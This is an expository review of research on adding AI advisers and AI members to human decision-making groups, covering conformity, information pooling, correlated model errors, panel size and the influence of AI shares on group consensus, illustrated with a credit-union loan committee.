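# AI members in human decision-making teams: how many, in what roles, with what dispositions

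## How groups decide, and where an AI can enter

A mixed decision-making group consists of people and one or more AI systems working on the same decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) lists medicine, law and education among the fields where an AI system already recommends and a person decides. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer arrangements, in which people bring their own assistants into meetings or organisations add a shared assistant to the workspace where a team talks. These assistants run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can follow a conversation and write into it. Whoever sets up a mixed group has to choose how many AI systems to include, what each may do, and whether it should tend to agree with people or question them. Much of the evidence on those choices comes from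 experiments that borrow methods from the psychology of human groups.

### Four positions for an AI

For example, a credit union might have a loan committee of three members, Ana, Ben and Carla, who read the applications, discuss them and vote. Two votes approve a loan. The credit union wants to add an AI system and could put it in any of four places.

| Position | What the AI does in the loan committee |
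|---|---|
| Adviser outside the group | Gives a recommendation when Ana, Ben or Carla asks for one, and takes no part in the meeting |
| Facilitator | Manages the discussion: sums up, prompts whoever has gone quiet, argues for no option |
| Member without a vote | Argues for or against the loan in the meeting, while only the three people vote |
| Member with a vote | Argues in the meeting and casts a fourth vote |

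An AI that takes part in the discussion is an AI member, whether or not it votes. If it does vote, the committee has four votes and can split two against two. Ana and Ben could previously approve a loan between them, but now they also need Carla, the AI or a rule for ties. An AI without a vote can still change how the people who listen to it vote, so whether it has a vote is a poor guide to how much influence it has.

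In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) sort AI systems by what they do in a discussion: moderation (enforcing the rules of the conversation), facilitation (keeping it moving and drawing in quiet members), mediation (rephrasing views to reduce friction) and debating (contributing opinions or critical questions). The first three suit a facilitator, while debating makes the AI a member of the group. Real systems can combine the two. Córdova and colleagues' assistant summarised the chat and nudged silent participants, as a facilitator would, but it also played devil's advocate by proposing an alternative when the group agreed too quickly.

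### Why a group can beat its members

Suppose an applicant's true risk of default is 20%. Ana estimates it at 14%, Ben at 27% and Carla at 22%. Their average is 21%, which is closer than any of the three estimates because Ana's is too low and the other two are too high, so their errors partly cancel. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, trace the first demonstration of this effect to Francis Galton, who collected the entries in a competition to guess the weight of an ox and found that their average was closer than the winning entry.

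The size of the gain depends on how far the members err independently. If each estimate has error variance σ², and the errors of any two members correlate at ρ, the average of n estimates has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

When members' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the variance of their average estimate is σ²/n, which keeps shrinking as the group grows. If each member is typically off by 6 percentage points, the average of three independent estimates is typically off by about 3.5 points. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the average of three is off by 4.9 points, and adding more members never brings it below 4.2. Votes behave similarly. Three people who are each right 70% of the time, independently, produce a correct majority 78% of the time, but if they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. An extra adviser, human or AI, therefore adds little if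 it makes the same mistakes as the others.

Discussion also helps because members can pool what they know and test each other's reasoning. Bang and Frith report that 10–20% of individuals solve the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about how to check a rule, compared with around 70% of groups. They attribute the success of open discussion to people learning how well supported each opinion is, so that a well-argued view counts for more than a merely confident one.

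### Conformity and groupthink

All of this assumes that members contribute their own judgement. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, tested whether they do. He seated one student in a group of seven to nine, where each person in turn said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line. People answering alone are wrong less than 1% of the time. On those 12 rounds, the 123 subjects went along with the majority in 36.8% of their answers, although about a quarter of them never did.

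Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but adding more opponents, even up to fifteen, hardly changed the rate. Breaking the unanimity mattered far more, since one partner who answered truthfully cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. Later studies still find the effect. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 people and found 33% errors, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications with an average of 25%, which is lower than Asch's own figure.

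On the loan committee, nobody faces more than two opponents. If an AI member sides with Ben and Carla against Ana, she faces three. In Asch's experiments, going from two opponents to three raised the share of wrong answers from 13.6% to 31.8%, but his data don't show whether people would react to an AI as they would to another person.

Asch's subjects yielded to the majority for different reasons. Some soon decided that they were wrong and the majority was right, while others suspected that the majority had fallen for an optical illusion but went along anyway. Deutsch and Gerard named these two motives in their 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational conformity means following others because their agreement looks like evidence about the facts. Normative conformity means following them to meet their expectations, and so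 to gain acceptance or avoid friction.

Deutsch and Gerard then varied Asch's set-up with 101 students, each of whom met a unanimous wrong majority 24 times:

- Face to face, students made 7.1 errors on average in the majority's direction. Behind partitions, answering by push-button, they made 5.9.
- When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, errors behind the partitions rose to 12.5. Nearly half of these students mentioned, unprompted, an obligation to the others.
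- When students wrote down their own answer on paper before they learned the others' answers, errors fell to between 1.4 and 2.5. The drop was smaller when they wrote on an erasable pad that nobody else would ever see.

The reward made accuracy more valuable, yet the answers got worse, which is hard to explain unless loyalty to the group played a part. Anonymity removed only some of the errors. Many students had not grasped that their answers were anonymous, so the experiment probably understates what anonymity can do, but even when it works, it addresses only normative conformity. A secret ballot protects Ana from her colleagues' irritation, but it doesn't help if she believes that three agreeing sources must be right. In that case, she needs to know whether the three reached their views separately.

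Groupthink is a less precise idea. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term with his case study of the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961, and Bang and Frith note that writers have since used it in many senses. The common theme is that members lose their independence and the group starts to behave like one individual. Bang and Frith give two causes, both of which raise ρ in the formula above. Members may converge under social influence, as in Asch's experiment, or they may be too alike from the start. If Ana, Ben and Carla all trained at the same bank and read the same credit report, their errors correlate before anyone has spoken, and asking them to work separately will not help.

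### Facts that only one member holds

A group of independent, well-meaning members can still fail if the decisive facts never come up. Researchers study this with the hidden profile task, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives a three-person example that can be applied to the loan committee. The committee has money for one loan, and a bakery and a garage have applied. Seven facts favour the bakery and four favour the garage, all equally weighty.

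| | Ana | Ben | Carla | All facts pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the bakery | 1 shared, 2 of her own | 1 shared, 2 of his own | 1 shared, 2 of her own | 7 |
| For the garage | 4 shared | 4 shared | 4 shared | 4 |
| Better applicant on these facts | Garage | Garage | Garage | Bakery |

Each member arrives with three facts for the bakery and four for the garage. A quick vote is unanimous and wrong.

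Discussion favours facts that everyone already has, which limits how well it can fix this. Suppose each member has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know then has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of coming up, while a fact that only Ana knows has a 40% chance. On average, the committee hears 3.2 of the seven facts for the bakery and 3.1 of the four for the garage, so the bakery's lead almost disappears. Stasser and Titus add a second bias: people tend to recall and argue for whatever supports their current preference. Everyone here starts out preferring the garage, so this bias tips the balance towards the wrong choice.

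Their experiment had groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student body president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of 18 groups picked the best candidate, compared with 18% of 38 groups when the researchers split the facts among the members. Discussion could make matters worse. In the version that steered everyone towards the same inferior candidate, his support rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after.

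Repetition is part of the problem. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) tested individuals rather than groups, playing them a recording with all the facts about four applicants for a shared flat. Without repetitions, listeners rated one applicant well above another, at about 60 against 46 on a 100-point scale. When the recording repeated the weaker applicant's strengths and the stronger one's faults, the gap disappeared, and an explicit warning to ignore repetitions did not restore it. Mentioning a fact once may therefore not be enough if the group has heard the familiar ones five times.

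Groups' failure to pool information that only some members hold is large and persistent. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues of 65 hidden profile studies, in which groups with information split among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. In the 2026 experiment by Córdova and colleagues, groups of three chose among candidates for a faculty post. Without AI, only 32.6% of groups agreed unanimously on the right candidate, and groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six facts about that candidate that only one member held.

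*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) attributes incomplete sharing to limits of time and effort. People also keep quiet out of fear. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defines psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking, so members do not expect to be embarrassed, rejected or punished for speaking up. She quotes two nurses from different teams in the same hospital on drug errors. One said that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager"; the other said, "You get put on trial!" Among 51 teams at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety asked for help, shared information and discussed mistakes more. The data are correlational, so open discussion could also make teams feel safer.

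Edmondson separates psychological safety from cohesiveness, since members of a close-knit team may not want to disagree with each other. Lee and colleagues also describe junior members who publicly agree with senior colleagues while privately disagreeing. If Carla joined the credit union last month, her two facts about the bakery are the most likely to go unmentioned.

### Measuring how a person uses advice

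The hidden profile task suits studies of an AI that takes part in the discussion. To study an adviser outside the group, researchers mostly use the judge-adviser procedure, in which a person gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Comparing the two answers shows what the advice changed.

Tsuchiya and Baba take two measures of reliance from it. The first is how often people switch to the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. A low switching score indicates under-reliance on the AI, and a low keeping score indicates over-reliance.

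Suppose Ana and Ben each predict whether ten past borrowers repaid their loans. They give the same first answers and see the same advice.

| Cases | First answer | AI's advice | Ana's final answer | Ben's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Right | Right | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right |
| 5–7 | Wrong | Right | 2 of 3 right | 3 of 3 right |
| 8–9 | Right | Wrong | 1 of 2 right | 0 of 2 right |
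| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Ana and Ben both started with six correct answers and finished with seven, the same score as the AI, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. Ana switched to correct advice in two cases out of three (67%) and kept a correct answer in one out of two (50%). Ben simply followed the AI, so he scored 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Someone who took the advice only when it was right would have reached nine.

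People's reliance on advice varies with the task, even when the adviser is equally accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba had Japanese crowdworkers make 50 yes-or-no predictions each, and every AI adviser was right on 35 of them. With a single adviser, people predicting whether someone earned over $50,000 switched to correct advice 59% of the time and kept a correct answer 49% of the time. When they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, the figures were 36% and 73%. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the greater self-reliance on the second task to its high stakes, which they had reminded participants about.

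The procedure makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, and in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, committing first removed most of the conformity. A committee member who hears the AI's view before forming their own may therefore follow it more readily than these percentages suggest.

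## How many AI advisers one person should consult

Ana could ask three or five AI advisers about each loan application instead of one, and compare their answers. A panel is a group of AI advisers that give recommendations to the same person. How much a panel helps Ana depends on how often its members make the same mistakes, and on what she does when they agree or disagree.

### The arithmetic of a majority

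Suppose each adviser correctly predicts 70% of the time whether a borrower will repay, and their errors are independent. With three advisers, all three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and exactly two are right in another 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five advisers, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

A second adviser doesn't improve Ana's accuracy if she tosses a coin whenever the two disagree. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, independently of the other, both are right in 49% of cases and they disagree in 42%, so Ana is right 49% + 21% = 70% of the time. For the same reason, a fourth adviser adds nothing to a panel of three if she settles ties by coin toss. But when two advisers disagree, Ana knows that one of them is wrong, and she can use her own view to decide between them. If she is right 64% of the time, independently of them,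 this raises her accuracy to 75.9%.

Now suppose that in half the cases the advisers all give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that in the other half they err independently. Most of the gain from a larger panel then disappears.

| Advisers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared answer in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% |
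| 5 | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 85% |

Shared answers also weaken unanimity as evidence. Three independent advisers all agree in 37% of cases, and they are right in 93% of those. If they give a shared answer half the time, they all agree in 69% of cases but are right in only 76% of those. With the same sharing, a unanimous panel of five is right slightly less often, in 74% of cases, because five independent answers seldom all match and so most of the unanimity comes from shared answers. Ana cannot tell from the answers alone whether her advisers reached them independently.

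### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, most of them with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched in 42% of such cases, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so panels will not necessarily become more diverse as models improve.

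A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the important measure is how often advisers are wrong on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

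The formula for the variance of an average converts this figure into a number of independent votes. If errors correlate at ρ, n advisers are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.39, three advisers are worth 1.7, five are worth 2.0 and nine are worth 2.2, and no number of them is worth more than 2.6. The majority of Kohli's nine models was right 72.0% of the time, where independent voting would have given about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. On two other sets of sentence problems the best model beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

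When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Ambiguity explains little of this result, though some "wrong" answers may just be minority readings of ambiguous sentence pairs. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Human annotators did better, and Kohli estimates that ten of them are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. If that carries over to lending, Ana may learn more from asking Ben than from asking another model.

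Choosing models from different companies sounds like an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel the errors of models from different companies correlated at 0.39, against about 0.44 for models from the same company, and the three most similar pairs all crossed company lines. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not buy much. If two advisers accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they both accept it with probability

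p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two advisers each approve 30% of the borrowers who will default, and their errors correlate at 0.36, both approve 16.6% of these borrowers. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5%. Lowering each adviser's error rate to 25%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 13.0%.

Those two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for same-family and mixed-family pairs drawn from 15 models with public weights. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. In same-family pairs, 9.8% of false claims were accepted by both models, compared with 8.9% in mixed pairs. When the researchers read the same activity another way, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Someone building a panel should therefore look first at each model's accuracy on the task.

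The same researchers offer a partial check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Ana could ask each adviser separately whether the borrower will repay and whether the borrower will default. If two advisers say yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. In the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It misses cases where both advisers consistently give the same wrong answer.

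Figures for pairs of models also understate how often a large panel fails as a whole. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including several newer than Kohli's, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. Based on the correlations between pairs, the expected rate of such shared failures was about 2%. Because there were only 17 of these failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

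Even when one adviser has the right answer, somebody has to recognise it. In a smaller test with 15 models and a mix of subjects, Chen's best model was right on 92.3% of questions, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. Always picking a correct model when there was one would therefore have added 4.4 percentage points, but four automated methods of choosing which model to trust achieved almost none of that gain. Combining models did help when they were about equally good and failed on different questions. Ana can test whether her advisers meet those two conditions by running them on loans whose outcome the credit union already knows. If one adviser is clearly the best on those loans, adding weaker ones may only dilute its advice.

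### What people do with a panel

These measurements assume that somebody counts the votes, but a person who reads several recommendations may weigh them differently. Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people weigh them. Each of their 348 participants worked on one of three tasks: predicting income, predicting reoffending (both described earlier), or predicting whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again.

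In the main study, 260 of the participants each had one, three or five advisers for all 50 of their cases. Each adviser was a decision tree, a program that reaches its answer through a chain of simple rules. The researchers built many trees from random samples of the same 500 training cases and kept those that were right on exactly 70% of the test cases. A language model turned the three main reasons for each tree's answer into a short explanation. Participants gave a first answer, read the advice one adviser at a time, and then gave a final answer.

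Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, final accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending. Five advisers did not significantly beat one on any task, though the difference on the dating task was close to significant (p = 0.064).

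Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that five advisers bring no more benefit than three, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Each combination of task and panel size had only 26 to 32 participants, and a result that narrowly misses significance does not show that five advisers are worse than three. The gain from three advisers is also small. On the income task it was 3.1 percentage points, whereas a majority of three independent advisers would be right 8.4 points more often than a single adviser.

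How the panel split mattered much more than its size. The table below gives the two measures of reliance, which are switching to correct advice and keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong. The majority's answer counts as the panel's advice.

| Panel's votes | Income: switched | Income: kept | Reoffending: switched | Reoffending: kept | Dating: switched | Dating: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
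| 3–0 | 90% | 21% | 54% | 42% | 59% | 32% |
| 2–1 | 46% | 60% | 31% | 75% | 37% | 65% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 20% | 68% | 58% | 63% | 44% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 51% | 35% | 50% | 43% | 62% |
| 3–2 | 31% | 68% | 22% | 84% | 24% | 67% |

A unanimous panel strongly influenced people, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task, three agreeing advisers led participants to correct 90% of their mistakes but also to abandon 79% of the right answers that the panel contradicted. One dissenter among the three weakened both effects on every task. As in Asch's experiments, the dissenter served as an ally, because on a yes-or-no question anyone who disagrees with the majority agrees with the dissenter.

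The evidence for including one dissenter in a panel of five is weaker. With a dissenter, people switched to a correct majority less often on the reoffending task, but the dissenter did not significantly change how often they kept a right answer on any task. On the reoffending task that rate fell, though not significantly, from 58% to 50%. The rate differed significantly only on the income task, between unanimous panels and those that split 3–2.

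Participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones after a 3–2 split, whereas a 4–1 split improved accuracy on all three tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to confusion, and confidence did fall on two of the tasks. A simpler explanation may be that a 3–2 majority is no more reliable than a single adviser. If five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, a 3–2 majority is right in only 70% of cases, compared with 93% for a 4–1 majority. If close splits also tend to occur on harder cases, a 3–2 majority is even less reliable.

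Participants gave different reasons for following a majority. One wrote, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", which is informational conformity. Others described pressure from hearing the same view repeatedly, which is closer to normative conformity. To separate these motives, Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AI more intelligent, followed the majority more often. Three of the 18 correlations were significant, but about one would be by chance alone, so the study gives little evidence about which motive dominates.

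In a separate test with 88 new participants, the three advisers on a panel had photographs of faces, names and a conversational tone. Accuracy, switching and keeping did not differ significantly from those with the plain panel. On the dating task, people expected the human-like advisers to save them more effort (4.2 against 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 6). On the income task, they felt more strongly that the decision was their own (3.9 against 3.1). With groups of about 30, the test could easily have missed a modest effect on behaviour, but it showed no sign that a human appearance makes a panel much harder to resist.

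### Whether following a unanimous panel is a mistake

The figures for unanimous panels suggest conformity but don't prove it, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when their advisers agreed. The trees agreed wherever their rules gave the same answer, which tends to be where a profile clearly favors one answer, so these cases may have been easier. On the income task, participants were already so accurate on these cases before seeing the advice that it brought no improvement.

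Agreement among advisers is also a good reason to trust an answer, provided their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose Ana is right 64% of the time and a unanimous panel is right 80% of the time. If she cannot tell when the panel is wrong, her best policy is to follow it every time. She would then score 0% on keeping her right answers when the panel is wrong, and the researchers would call this over-reliance, although it makes her more accurate overall. They acknowledge that following unanimous panels generally improved their participants' accuracy.

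An experiment that tests whether people respond to agreement itself has to make agreement uninformative about accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether sellers' prices for used cars were reasonable. An AI advised them after judging each car three times, once from its photographs, once from its specifications, and once from both. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers selected the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

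Seeing the separate verdicts made people follow the AI more. When it was right, they followed it 74.7% of the time instead of 69.8%. When it was wrong, they overrode it 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9%. The change came from the cars on which the two verdicts agreed, while visible disagreement did not affect people's decisions. Agreement persuaded people even though it did not indicate whether the AI was right, so the result cannot be explained by those cases being easier.

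The two verdicts came from one system, and people might treat three separately named advisers differently. The participants' habit is also sensible in ordinary life, where agreement usually carries information. It even helped them somewhat here, because they trusted the AI too little. Across the experiment, they overrode its advice in 30.5% of cases, and in about two-thirds of those they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Their accuracy did not exceed 67% in any version, while the AI alone would have scored 75%.

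Ana gains by yielding to her advisers' agreement if they are better than she is and err fairly independently. If they repeat one another, she will probably yield just as readily but gain little.

### Second opinions

People who want to check an AI's advice may look for one more opinion. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments on the effect of a second opinion. Participants decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, most participants also saw another person's judgement of every review. Those who did followed the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They took longer over each review and felt more confident in their correct answers.

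In the second experiment, some of the 516 participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI. This made no difference, so people seem to have responded to the content of the second opinion rather than its source.

It is unsurprising that accuracy did not improve, since when two advisers disagree, the person has to break the tie. Some of the second opinions were also poor. Lu and colleagues chose them to match the AI's answer on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews. An opinion that matched on only 30% differed from the AI on 14 of the 20 reviews. Because the AI was wrong on just five, the second opinion was wrong on at least nine of those 14, and right on at most 11 of the 20. A better second adviser might have helped more.

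In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once followed the AI's wrong advice less often, without rejecting its correct advice more often. This improvement appeared only when the second opinions usually matched the AI's answers. The researchers compared those who asked with similar people who had no such option, but because participants chose whether to ask, the result is less secure than one from random assignment.

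For questions like Ana's, which have a right answer that can eventually be checked, it is best to start with one adviser that has done well on the credit union's past loans and keep others in reserve for the applications she is unsure about. If she prefers a panel for every application, three is the best-supported size. A fourth member would add nothing to a simple majority, and going from three members to five would add only about a quarter of an independent vote at the correlations Kohli found. Either way, she should write down her own prediction first so it can serve as a separate vote.

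### Questions without a right answer

A credit union also has to decide questions that past loan records cannot settle, such as whether to lend to a business that some members find objectionable. Agreement among advisers on such questions does not show that they are correct, but it may still sway people.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The chatbots took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. Everyone heard the same prepared arguments, divided among the chatbots, so mainly the number of speakers varied. The experiment used GPT-4, now several generations old, for short replies between the arguments.

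People who faced three opposing chatbots moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five chatbots did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents provoked resistance, though they did not test this. The effect of three appeared for video games but not for self-driving cars. When the chatbots agreed with participants, people who talked with five ended up with more extreme views than people who talked with three, but neither group differed significantly from those who talked with one.

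Participants also felt more obliged to agree with several opposing chatbots than with one. Their average rating on a seven-point scale was 2.9 for one chatbot and about 3.8 for three or five. One participant compared the experience to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". A host chatbot sometimes pointed out that the others all agreed, which probably added to the pressure. However, the number of chatbots made no difference to how much people said the chatbots' opinions had informed their own, so in this study several chatbots produced normative conformity without a measurable increase in informational conformity.

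This differs from Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, where some participants openly treated a majority as evidence. The difference is partly due to the tasks, since a majority can be evidence about someone's income in a way that it cannot be about whether a policy is good. The designs also differed. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers used different rules to reach their answers, whereas the extra chatbots in the discussion study made no arguments that a single chatbot would not have made. Participants had good reason to treat those chatbots as one source, yet many still felt pressure to agree. An operator can easily add more chatbots, so the number of AIs that share an opinion on a matter of values deserves little weight unless people know where the opinions came from.

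An additional AI can also influence someone without trying to persuade them. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), an AI urged 480 people to improve their eating habits. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation as a companion, received the same urging, and at first raised doubts. Yuu was persuaded in the third of five rounds in two of these groups and stayed doubtful to the end in the other. Some participants had chatted with Yuu about everyday habits beforehand.

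Among people who had chatted with Yuu, those who saw it become persuaded changed their attitude by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than those who saw it stay doubtful. Without the earlier chat, a persuaded Yuu was less effective by 0.43 points. Compared with having no companion, a persuaded Yuu made no significant difference, while a doubtful one reduced the attitude change by 0.36 points. The clearer result is that a doubtful AI made people harder to persuade, although the study's title suggests that people follow an AI that gives in.

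Before the conversation, Sasaki and Inaba trained all participants to judge whether an AI had accepted an argument, and this may have made participants pay unusual attention to Yuu's reactions. They measured intentions right after the conversation and did not track what participants ate afterward.

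## How large a share of a group can be AI

Unlike advisers on a panel, who give their answers to a single decision-maker, AI members talk to the whole group, hear the replies and speak again, so their views can spread from person to person. AIs built on the same model also tend to start with similar views. If a committee adds several of them, people hear much the same opinion from more than one member and may move towards it each time.

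A simple model shows how much influence this can give the AIs. Take the applicant whose risk of default Ana, Ben and Carla put at 14%, 27% and 22%, an average of 21%. Suppose the committee adds two AI members built on the same model, and both say 30%. The five talk in pairs. After each conversation, a person moves one-fifth of the way towards the other's estimate, while an AI moves one-tenth. If they keep talking, everyone ends up at 26.1%, a weighted average of the starting estimates in which each member's weight is one divided by the fraction they move. Each person has a weight of 5 and each AI a weight of 10, so the two AIs have 57% of the influence with 40% of the seats.

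### Agreeing on a description

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AIs in groups of 24 that played a describing game for 40 rounds. In each round, members formed random pairs, and both partners saw the same abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. Each partner described it in one sentence, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were in meaning. People earned more for closer matches. They knew that some partners might be AIs, but not how many. The AIs ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model well behind today's best.

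Consensus strength is the average similarity between all members' descriptions in the last round, where 1 would mean that they were identical.

| AIs among 24 members | Share | Consensus strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.59 |
| 18 | 75% | 0.73 |

Agreement was strong in groups with a few AIs or with many, and weak in between. Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences in which side adapted to the other. With three AIs, the AIs seemed to shift towards the people's wording more than people shifted towards theirs, though the difference was not significant with so few AIs. With eight or more, people shifted more than the AIs did. In between, neither side shifted enough to produce strong agreement.

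The groups with three and 18 AIs both reached strong agreement, but on different kinds of descriptions. The words that lasted included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three AIs, and "triangle" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 18. A language model rated how much each description likened the figure to something real, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 in the group with three AIs and 0.05 in the group with 18. People in the group with 18 AIs also said they agreed less with the final description, even though they had adopted it.

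To measure the AIs' share of the final wording, the researchers traced each lasting word back to the first three rounds in which members used it. The score corrects for group size, so 50% would mean that AIs and people contributed equally per head. When AIs made up a third of the group, they scored 60.7%, meaning that each AI used these words about 1.5 times as often as each person did. That works out at roughly 44% of the early uses, although the paper presents the score as 60.7% of the final words. When AIs made up a third of the group, they had less than a proportional influence on the underlying ideas, but when they made up three-quarters, their score for ideas reached 100%.

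The AIs' behaviour mattered as well as their number. Chen and colleagues repeated the game with eight AIs and changed their instructions. Stubborn AIs, told to keep their own wording, reduced consensus strength by a further 9.6%, and the ratio of their influence on ideas to their influence on words rose from 0.6 to 1.3. Accommodating AIs, told to reuse their partner's phrasing, barely changed consensus strength and lowered that ratio to 0.34. Similarly, in the simple model above, an AI that moves less has more influence on the final position, but the group takes longer to reach it.

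A weaker model from the same family, again in eight of the 24 seats, raised consensus from 0.53 to 0.73, slightly above the all-human group. The researchers think the model could not keep its wording consistent, which let people converge among themselves. That may be only part of the reason. The consensus score includes the AIs' own descriptions, so inconsistent AIs should have lowered it unless they also drifted towards what people were writing.

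After the game, people reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner was an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt that partner's description. They were 0.46 points less willing, on a five-point scale, when they thought the partner was an AI, even after the researchers adjusted for how close the description was to their own and to the group's. The preference reversed in the group with 18 AIs, but that group had only six people. Because people were guessing, some may have attributed descriptions they already disliked to an AI. People were also more willing to adopt descriptions close to the group's average. The researchers call this conformity pressure, but it was also a sensible way to earn money, since the game paid for matching.

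The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one group at each share. Two all-human groups might differ as much as some of these groups did, so the dip in the middle needs to be replicated before anyone plans around a one-third threshold. The game also had no correct answer, and weak agreement meant only that members had failed to settle on a wording. Chen and colleagues suggest that a middling share of AIs could protect a group from groupthink, but there is no evidence that weak agreement would improve a decision.

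### When members need to make different choices

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran eight mixed groups at each share of AI members. The twenty members of a group repeatedly chose between two roads. A road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the fraction of members on it, so the best outcome for the group was an even split, which gave everyone 60 minutes. Before each round, a message named the road that had been less crowded and warned that many drivers might now switch to it. The AIs ran on GPT-5.4 mini with its reasoning turned off.

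| AIs among 20 members | Average time | People's time | AIs' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 min | 62 min | – |
| 5 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 62 min | 57 min | 67 min |
| 15 | 71 min | 44 min | 80 min |
| 20 | 96 min | – | 96 min |

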